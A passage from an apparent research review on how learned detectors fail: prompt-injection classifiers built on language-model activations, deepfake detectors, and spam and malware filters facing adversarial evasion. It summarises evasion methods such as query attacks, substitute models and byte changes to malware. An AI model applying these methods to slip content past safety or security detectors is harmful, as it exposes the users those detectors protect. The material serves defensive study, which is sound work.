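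*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 such datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and recorded the numbers in the model's final layer at the end of the prompt. It then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

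With ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a random fifth of the data, the detector had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and pooled the results, the AUC was 0.912, or 8.4 points lower. He found gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so he could also compare accuracy on each of them:

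| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The gaps range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. They are approximate because the two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples of it. Accuracy on deepset was low even when the detector was trained with that dataset, and its test set had only 116 prompts, so the small gap there doesn't show that the detector is robust.

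The enron row covers only ordinary business emails, so every error is a false positive. The false positive rate was 0.8% when the detector had trained on other emails from this collection and 17.4% when it had not. A company that used the detector without that training to screen an AI agent's email would block about one harmless message in six.

Joining datasets in this way makes it easy for a detector to learn shortcuts. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label, and a separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. But the gap also appeared in datasets with both labels, averaging 12.5 points across five of them.

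To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a longer list of features that people can often interpret. He trained the detector on these features and compared each feature's weight with its weight after he removed a dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all datasets present, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, then the feature's retention is

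rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. A value near 0 means its weight comes from one dataset, and a negative value means its weight changes sign when a dataset is removed. One feature that fired much more often on malicious prompts kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the jayavibhav dataset.

He counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. In the Llama model, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. In Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, the share was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. For the Llama model, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

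Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the 8.4-point gap. Deleting the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. When he tried to remove the information that identifies a dataset from the model's internal numbers, overall accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections and fell by 34.4 on another, so some of that information also seems to help identify attacks. None of the seven standard remedies he tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

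The gap may also arise because leaving out a dataset can remove a type of attack that hardly appears elsewhere, so that the test holds out both a source and an attack family. Results for individual datasets are also erratic. With InjecAgent left out of training, the detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, while one built on a small Qwen model caught none. The average gap of 8 points is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a new dataset.

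Fomin also ran two ready-made prompt injection detectors on his collection. Their developers had started from the same language model and trained it on examples of prompt injection. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside data. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Deepfakes from social media

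The largest losses are in deepfake detection. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free deepfake-checking service, and from posts on X. They labeled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images by checking sources and looking for signs of AI manipulation.

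They ran nine unmodified open-source detectors on this collection and compared the results with those on the detectors' original test data. They then trained each detector further (fine-tuned it) on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the other 40%.

| Detector | Medium | AUC on original tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
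| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the video rows of their table average a fall of about 41%. These relative falls understate the loss because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. A detector that drops from 1.0 to 0.5 has lost 50% of its score but does no better than guessing. Most of the nine detectors came close to that.

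The collection is harder to classify than a random sample of social media, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio results have further problems. The open-source audio detectors accept only four seconds at a time, so Chandra and colleagues cut the recordings into pieces, some of which were silent. They also used commercial detectors to help label some recordings, which may have inflated the scores of the commercial audio detectors they tested.

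None of this is enough to explain why a detector would fall to chance level. Fine-tuning raised the AUC of all three audio detectors to about 0.9, so the recordings contained usable evidence that the detectors had not originally learned to use. But the fine-tuned detectors were tested only on held-out data from the same collection, so we can infer little from their scores about how they would do on deepfakes from 2026.

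*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) challenged the image results. UFD is a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and their captions. Chandra and colleagues had reported 63% accuracy for it after fine-tuning, but it had learned to call every image fake, which is right about 61% of the time in this collection. Castaneda and colleagues used the same 60/40 split of the images, tried different learning rates, and retrained the whole network, not just the classifier. Accuracy rose to 81%, against 82% for the best commercial detector, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 789 test images.

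The most accurate network's accuracy on the images set aside for tuning ranged from 61% to 85%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Chandra and colleagues had therefore underestimated what open methods can do with suitable training data. But Castaneda and colleagues trained on images from the collection they tested on, so their result doesn't refute the main finding that detectors trained on older data barely work on this collection.

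### New generators and new photographs

In a collection from social media, the generators, subjects, compression and cameras all change at once. More controlled tests can separate some of these changes. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) is by Pirogov and Artemev, who work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. They used two popular tools, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make more than 500,000 face swaps from three public collections of face photographs. Four of the six open-source detectors they tested had an overall AUC below 0.61 on Inswapper's pictures.

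SBI was the best detector on SimSwap's pictures, with an AUC of 0.955, but it scored only 0.759 on Inswapper's. Its developers trained it on fakes they made by blending two altered versions of the same photograph, rather than on existing deepfakes, so it had to learn general traces of blending. This may be why it did comparatively well, though those traces were evidently weaker in Inswapper's output.

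Changing the photographs could matter as much as changing the tool. A detector called MAT had an AUC of 0.988 on SimSwap pictures based on one photograph collection and 0.490 on those based on another. On a third collection its AUC was 0.901, but its accuracy at the default threshold was 50.3%, about what it would get by labeling every picture fake. On that collection, as with the phishing filters that Hakim and colleagues tested, the detector still usually ranked fakes above real pictures, but the default threshold no longer separated them well.

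Results this varied raise the question of what a good benchmark score shows about a detector. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* using a deliberately simple detector. They took large networks that other researchers had trained on ordinary video, images or speech, left them unchanged, and fitted a linear classifier to their internal features. They argue that if this detector does nearly as well as a specialised one, a high score on the benchmark doesn't require special knowledge of forgery.

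For video, Pagon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on real clips and on fakes from a single generator, then tested it on 31 generators. It had an average AUC of 0.885, and the best specialised detector had 0.898. On a face-swap benchmark the figures were 0.797 and 0.830. The comparison somewhat favours the simple classifier, because they tried many network layers and report the one that scored best on the test data. The choice of layer made a large difference on the face-swap benchmark, where a classifier on the sixth layer reached 0.797 and one on the eleventh was at chance.

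Another possible explanation is that general features do well because they are good evidence of forgery, not because the benchmarks are too easy. Castaneda and colleagues had success with retrained general-purpose networks on real social media images, which gives this explanation some support.

The results for individual generators are stronger evidence of a drop. The video classifier's AUC ranged from 1.00 on the generator in its training data to 0.63 on Wan. An audio classifier caught every fake from some speech generators but only 39.2% of those from another. Pagon and colleagues found that difficulty depended partly on whether a generator's output was closer to the real examples in the training data or to the fake ones. A new generator can therefore be an easy test if its output resembles fakes the detector trained on.

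### Detectors built for a different threat

Developers built many deepfake detectors when a typical deepfake was a real video with someone else's face pasted in, and they often trained them on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of such face manipulations. Current video generators produce the whole scene from a written description or a single picture, so there may be no pasted face to find.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent detectors on this newer kind of fake. They chose 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking in public, and had a language model describe each scene. Seven video generators then produced 2,420 matching clips. All clips last five seconds and have the same resolution and video format, and the researchers excluded any with captions or watermarks. These controls remove several obvious shortcuts that detectors could use.

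All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. Their AUC ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, a newer collection of manipulated faces, but from 0.440 to 0.697 on DF26. The detector that scored highest on Celeb-DF++ scored only 0.498 on DF26, no better than chance. The detectors worked on new data as long as the fakes were manipulated faces.

Shykula and colleagues looked at two of the detectors more closely and found that both did worse on commercial generators than on open-source ones. One had an AUC of 0.345 on commercial clips, so it tended to rate the fakes as more authentic than the real videos. The benchmark's design may explain part of this difference. The commercial clips cover only two of its three settings, and the researchers generated all of them from text, whereas some of the open-source clips started from a real frame.

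People also found the new clips hard. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% on two other recent datasets. They also recognised 76.0% of the real videos, so they were about twice as likely to call a video fake when it was fake as when it was real. That is better than guessing, although Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% near chance.

New data can help if detectors fail on such material because of their training data, but not if they fail because of how they work. The error analysis in Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains evidence of both problems. Before fine-tuning, two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from the newer type of generator. Fine-tuning on a collection that included such videos reduced this deficit to 5.4%. For videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or background, the deficit grew from 17.4%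 to 35.5% after fine-tuning, because accuracy on these videos didn't keep pace with accuracy on the rest. Chandra and colleagues point out that most video detectors are designed on the assumption that any manipulation will be in the face, and examples of altered backgrounds are of little use to a detector that examines only faces.

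## How does an adversary adapt to a learned detector?

An attacker looks for a detector's weak points, whereas ordinary data drift happens without regard to them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) noted that methods for handling concept drift don't solve this problem, because they allow for data that changes over time but not in response to the detector. The paper treated evasion as an optimisation problem, and most later research has done the same.

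### The cheapest change that works

As before, s(x) is the detector's score for an input x, t is the threshold, and A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that still serve the attacker's purpose. Let c(x, x′) be what it costs the attacker to turn x into x′, in money, effort or lost persuasiveness. The attacker's problem is to

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in A(x), subject to s(x′) ≤ t.

Dalvi and colleagues added that attackers will make the change only if they gain more from success than they lose by making it. A spammer won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything. A defender can therefore stop an attack without making evasion impossible, as long as the attacker would lose more by evading the detector than they would gain.

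Suppose a linear spam filter flags every message that scores above 0, and a spammer's message scores 2.8. The spammer knows some innocuous words that each subtract 0.5 from the score. Adding five of them lowers the score to 0.3, which is still too high. A sixth lowers it to −0.2, and the message gets through. In general, if message x scores s(x), the threshold is t, and each added word subtracts w, the spammer needs (s(x) − t)/w words, rounded up.

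The defender now collects some of these messages and retrains the filter. Because the words have become common in spam, their weight halves, so each subtracts only 0.25. Eleven words leave the score at 0.05, and twelve bring it to −0.2, so the spammer can still get past the filter, but at twice the cost. If each word costs 1 unit and a delivered message is worth 20, adding twelve words is still worthwhile. If a delivered message is worth only 10, it was worthwhile before retraining, when six words were enough, but no longer is.

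If a defender raises the threshold from 0 to 1 to reduce false alarms, the adversary needs only four words to evade the detector instead of six, using the original weights.

Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter when Dalvi and colleagues wrote, is linear in this sense. It gives each word a weight that reflects how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Since words differ in weight and some may take more effort to change than others, finding the changes that evade the filter with the least effort is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to reach a target value with the cheapest selection of items. The general problem is hard in theory, but their algorithm took half a second or less per email on average.

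The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could add up to 20 words to a message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

### Evasion with nothing but verdicts

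Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) therefore assumes that the attacker has only a message that the filter flags, a message that it passes, and the ability to send test messages and see whether the filter flags them. Anyone with an email account behind the filter has all three.

They proved that such an attacker can get close to the smallest change that evades any linear filter, using a number of queries that stays practical as features are added. For features that are either present or absent, such as words, working out whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Yet if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one. The attacker starts from a message that passes the filter and repeatedly reduces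 its differences from the intended spam, without reconstructing the filter.

Lowd and Meek tried this attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, which was 14% and 17% above the minimum. The search took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, partly because the researchers allowed only limited changes at that stage.

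A spammer sending millions of messages can add the same list of words that help spam pass the filter to all of them, rather than find the best words for each one. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
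|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| The first helpful words that a search found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| The most helpful words that a search found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The figures in the first row assume that the attacker picked the right collection of ordinary English. Words from news articles worked best against naive Bayes, but an attacker using the same list would have needed 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. Random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers had already padded their messages with them.

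The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in the ordinary test, but an attacker who could send queries could evade it much more easily. It relied on a few very large weights. For the median blocked message, the single feature most helpful to the attacker could supply 63% of the score reduction needed to get past the filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Retraining worked much better here than in the example with twelve words. The query attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek added disguised spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But Lowd and Meek didn't report a new search against the retrained filters, and they wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

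### Gradients and substitute models

The best word to add to a message is always the same against a linear filter, but in a non-linear detector, such as a neural network, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) therefore used the gradient, which lists how fast the detector's score changes with each feature at the current input. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first demonstration that optimisation could defeat learned detectors, and it came before researchers found the same weakness in deep networks.

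Biggio and colleagues also turned the problem around. Their attacker has a fixed budget B for changes and tries to get the lowest possible score:

minimise s(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B.

An input that scores just below the detector's threshold will be caught if the defender lowers the threshold slightly. Aiming well below it gives the attacker a margin for error.

Researchers tested an evasion method on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure, and their thresholds flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal can corrupt the file. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector almost always evaded it by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

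A less informed attacker knew the detector's features and model type, but not its weights or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, obtained the detector's label for each, trained a substitute model on the labeled files, and attacked the substitute. The resulting changes worked on the real detector almost as often as the fully informed attacker's.

Attacks transfer this way because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to rely on similar features. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose each added word subtracts 0.5 from the score in the spammer's substitute but only 0.4 in the real filter. The six words that defeat the substitute leave the real score at 0.4, so the filter flags the message, but seven words would have worked. A spammer who can't check the verdict can add a few extra words to be safe. Transfer fails outright only if the real filter gives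 none of the added words a negative weight.

The neural networks in the PDF experiment at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat far from the threshold, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewarded resemblance to known harmless files. The attack succeeded far more often, which showed that the networks' apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the original attack. Biggio and colleagues suggested that detectors should enclose the harmless class more tightly, so that an attacker has to imitate harmless files closely, but they expected this to increase false positives.

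### What each kind of access costs

The studies cover a range of access, from complete knowledge of the model to none.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker finds good changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Computes the gradient, which covers every feature at once | Obtaining the model |
| Scores | Changes one feature at a time and compares the scores | About one query per feature |
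| Verdicts only | Works close to the threshold, where one change can flip the verdict | Usually many more queries |
| Similar data | Trains a substitute and attacks it offline | Data and computing, with a risk that the attack won't transfer |

An attacker who sees a linear filter's scores can learn the exact weights of 23,000 candidate words with 23,001 queries, one for the original message and one for each added word. In the study of good words, attackers who saw only verdicts needed 62,000 to 69,000 queries just to find the best words. Scores from a non-linear detector are less useful because each feature's effect changes as the attack proceeds, so the attacker has to measure it again.

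An attacker without gradients can also guess which changes to make. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidate changes. The same search could be run with randomly chosen candidates, but this should take more tries because the gradient directs the search to the important parts of the file.

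Lowd and Meek doubted that making some verdicts random would stop such searches, since an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Random verdicts would also let some spam through.

### Many tries

An attacker without a reliable disguise can still try many unreliable ones. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

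1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a detector stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of getting through at least once.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. The table shows four situations in which the first try has the same 5% chance on average.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|
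| Every try has an independent 5% chance | 92% |
| The attacker resends one message to a filter that never changes its verdict | 5% |
| One target in ten lets through half of all tries, and the rest let through none | 10% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point after each failure | almost 100% |

The third row reflects a general rule. If some targets are easier to get past than others, and tries against any one target are independent, an average success rate of 5% per try means the chance that at least one of fifty tries succeeds is at most 92%. The actual chance can be far lower, because most of the successes may come from a few weak targets. A success rate averaged over many targets therefore can't be put into the formula unless we know how much the targets vary.

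The fourth row describes an attacker who learns from failures. The formula underestimates this attacker's chance of success, which reaches 93% after 18 tries.

The spam experiments depart from the independence assumption in both directions. In some runs, Lowd and Meek's attacker never found a place to start, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others, at least under the rules they set. The other runs succeeded because the attacker used each verdict to choose what to test next. The independence assumption would be exactly true if verdicts were random. If a filter let through a random 5% of spam regardless of content, someone who sent the same message fifty times would have a 92% chance of getting it through at least once.

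The value of a single success also depends on the attacker. A spammer gains little if one message in fifty arrives, while someone trying to break into a company may need only one employee to open one file.

### Who moves last

A defender has to put a detector into use before anyone can try to evade it, so the attacker gets to respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the idea to spam filters. Ordinary training chooses the weights w that give the lowest loss on past mail. Their defender instead minimises

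L(w, r(w)),

where L is the defender's loss and r(w) is the mail that spammers will send once they know the weights are w.

Brückner and Scheffer contrasted this with models in which both sides choose at the same time. Those models assume that spammers know nothing about the filter when they write their messages, which stops being true once spammers can test it. Keeping a filter secret therefore doesn't remove the attacker's advantage of moving second, though it makes the advantage harder to use. They also argued against assuming that the attacker wants to harm the defender as much as possible. A fraudster wants profit, so preparing for the most harmful attack can make a filter needlessly strict.

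In the earlier spam filter example, a defender who anticipates evasion can compensate by lowering the threshold. Suppose each added word lowers a message's score by 0.5 and spammers will add at most six words, so they can lower any score by up to 3. With the threshold at 0, every spam message that originally scored 3 or less gets through. If the defender moves the threshold to −3, the filter again catches all spam that originally scored above 0, however the spammers respond. But legitimate senders have no reason to add words, so the filter also flags every legitimate message that scores between −3 and 0. When nearly all mail is legitimate, that may be far too many false positives.

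Hardt and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification* (2015), studied a general version of this order of moves, in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" makes the best reply. They showed that, for one class of cost functions, the Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable result. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) explains that the best classifier for this class is always a threshold rule, like the one in the example, but calls the condition on costs "strong and somewhat unrealistic". For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best result is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve is also computationally hard. Both hardness results are worst-case, so they don't rule out good solutions for particular detectors.

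Brückner and Scheffer made their version solvable by assuming, among other things, that the attacker can produce any combination of features. That assumption favours the attacker, because many combinations don't correspond to any working email or program.

Dalvi and colleagues had earlier let the defender respond to the attacker, using a filter that calculates, for each incoming message, which spam messages the attacker might have disguised to look like it. This filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages with added words, while the ordinary filter had missed all of them, and it flagged no legitimate mail. But the test assumed that the defender knew exactly how the spammer chose the words and that the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic.

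Dalvi and colleagues had a spam filter and spammers adapt to each other over repeated rounds, and the game never stabilized. Once spammers used a word heavily, the retrained filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the word, so it became rare in spam and useful as a disguise again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but in every round it did better than a filter that ignored the spammers' strategy.

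### The input still has to work

Much of this theory describes the attacker as changing features, but an attacker can only send emails, files or network traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), distinguish between the feature space, where the detector works, and the problem space of real objects. An attack found in the feature space is useful only if some working object has the features it requires. For the PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to create such a file, because adding an object to a PDF raises the matching keyword count. They noted that it is harder to create an object that matches other kinds of features, such as counts of short sequences of characters or bytes.

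Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended results of a change "side-effect features". Suppose an attacker hides a malicious program by inserting pieces of a harmless one. Each piece contains a feature that subtracts 0.5 from the score, but also other code that adds 0.3. Each piece therefore lowers the score by only 0.2, so a program that scores 2.8 needs fourteen pieces instead of six. If the side effects added 0.5 or more, inserting pieces would never work. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to search for changes that do work. The attacker can follow the gradient and look for real changes that match it, or start with changes known to keep the program working and see which ones lower the score.

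Such limits can reduce evasion but don't necessarily prevent it. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, requiring synonyms let the filter catch 73 more of the 481 spam messages, but the rule against removing keywords didn't protect the PDF detectors at all. The effect of a limit depends on whether the adversary can still make an easy change that looks harmless.

### Queries, and what real attackers do

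Test messages cost money, and the defender may notice them. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails past the filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Being noticed can limit an attacker more than the price of each try. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of evading the detector on each try, and each failure carries a 10% risk that the defender blocks the attacker permanently. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or 34%, even if the attacker plans unlimited tries. This assumes that the attacker can't come back with a new account. Some defences look for series of similar queries and reject them, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) disputes how much protection they give.

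Published success rates may also overstate how well query attacks work outside the laboratory. Studies of image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than those studies had reported. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

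It is also unclear how many real attackers use these methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, observed that practitioners remain sceptical of the field despite thousands of papers on the weaknesses of learned models. They worked with large companies on three case studies, one of which included 100 "evasive" phishing pages. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), citing work led by Apruzzese, reports no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

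*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

This evidence is incomplete because defenders mostly study attacks that they caught, and they can't tell from a message that gets through whether its sender used a gradient, a substitute model or a guess. A few skilled attackers could be using advanced methods unnoticed. But for bulk attacks, the preference for simple methods makes economic sense. A spammer who can get half of the blocked mail past a naive Bayes filter by adding 112 words, without querying the filter, has little reason to send 62,000 test messages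 to reduce the number of added words to 29.

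## How easily are malware detectors evaded in practice?

Malware authors have more freedom than spammers because nobody has to read the file. They can rewrite thousands of bytes as long as the program still runs. With this freedom, researchers nearly always evade old detectors that they can download and query without limit. They have had more trouble with current commercial products, but they have evaded some of those too.

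### The early attacks

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files, using the detectors' scores but not their weights. Their program made random changes to a file, kept the versions that scored lower, and changed those again. It opened the new versions in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running malware safely, and discarded any that no longer worked. For both detectors, it found evasive versions of all 500 malicious files in the study.

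In 2018, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to modify Windows malware to evade a detector. Their software chose from a list of changes that should leave a program working, such as adding an unused section, and was rewarded when the modified file passed the detector. According to a summary in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), the software evaded the detector 10–24% of the time on 200 files held back from its training. Choosing changes at random from the same list gave an evasion rate only about 2 percentage points lower.

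Randomly chosen changes could evade commercial products better than those chosen by the trained software, which had overfit to one detector. For one collection, a median of 54 of the 65 products on VirusTotal flagged the original files. The median fell to 26 after the trained software's changes and to 16 after random ones.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus software, a commercial product that relied on a learned model. They took the software apart and found that it strongly favoured files containing text from a particular video game, even though the text had nothing to do with what a program did. Appending such text to malware got all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 past the detector, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

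*Adversarial EXEmples*, a 2021 paper by Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, surveyed work showing that changing relatively few bytes of a Windows program could defeat learned detectors that examine programs without running them.

### A large test against an old model

Košťál and Jureček built a public collection of 77,943 altered Windows programs by running five attack programs, one of them in two versions, on real malware. For each original file, they kept the altered copy that scored lowest on EMBER, a public detector trained on files from 2018, with a preference for copies that hadn't grown much.

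| | Malware sorted by family | Malware sorted by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Originals that EMBER flagged | 18,750 (42.1%) | 25,204 (73.4%) |
| Flagged originals that evaded EMBER after changes | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
| Altered files in the published collection | 44,347 | 33,596 |

The evasion rates count only the files that EMBER initially flagged. Across both groups, the attacks succeeded on 41,680 of 43,954 such files, or 94.8%. EMBER had already missed more than half of the malware in the family group, so those files would have evaded it without any changes.

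Several choices made evasion easier. Three of the six set-ups tested their changes on EMBER itself, and an attack counted as a success if any one of the six worked. EMBER's developers had also chosen a strict threshold, meant to flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, though Košťál and Jureček did not check that rate for the version they used. They also did not check that the altered malware still ran. The attack programs are designed to preserve what a file does but sometimes break it, so the true success rates may be lower.

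Newer detectors were much harder to evade. EMBER2024, which Joyce and colleagues trained on files from 2023 and 2024, flagged 97.6% of the original malware in the family group, compared with EMBER's 42.1%. Košťál and Jureček retrained one of the attack programs to target EMBER2024 and describe its success rate as relatively low, without giving a figure. When they checked altered files on VirusTotal, most of ten leading antivirus products resisted well, but some of the others missed many of the files. They report these results only in charts, so there is no overall evasion rate to compare with the 98.35%.

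Košťál and Jureček conclude that every attack program they tried appears "incapable of evading advanced classifiers within reasonable time and space constraints". The success rates that they collected from earlier papers are less uniform:

| Attack program | Success against public detectors | Success against commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% (EMBER) | 92.63% and 98.52% on two products |
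| GAMMA, in a test by MalwareTotal's developers | 74.26% (EMBER) | 17.33% and 14.93% on the same two products |
| MAB-Malware | 74–97% | 32–48% |
| AMG | 53.84% (EMBER) | 2.31% on average |

All of the four except MalwareTotal did far worse on commercial products. A version of AMG that chose its changes at random scored 11.65% on them, better than the trained version, repeating the pattern from 2018. MalwareTotal relied on a commercial packer that runs only on Windows, so Košťál and Jureček substituted a free packer and retrained the software. Because of these changes, their weaker results don't refute the developers' figures.

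Success against EMBER shows that a detector of this kind gives little protection once attackers have their own copy to test against, but it is poor evidence about current products, which have newer training data. Many of these products also run suspicious files or check where they came from. Antivirus companies can also download the public collections that the original malware came from, so some products may have recognised the modified malware.

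But the leading products' resistance isn't strong evidence of security either. None of the six set-ups used a commercial product to guide its changes, so the result shows little about how those products would fare against an attacker who studies one closely, as Skylight Cyber's researchers did with Cylance.

### Evasion rates and narrow training

A low evasion rate can also come from a narrow test. Košťál and Jureček trained a separate detector on each group of malware. The one trained on the family group, which covers only 17 families, caught 99.2% of the malware in its held-out test but only 27.5% of the malware in the type group. The detector trained on the type group caught 87.7% of the malware in the family group.

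Yet the narrow detector looked more robust, because altered programs evaded it 26.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the other detector. Each detector was tested on altered malware from its own group, so the narrow one was tested only on families it had been trained on. Comparing the evasion rates alone would favor the narrow detector, even though it missed nearly three quarters of the malware from elsewhere.

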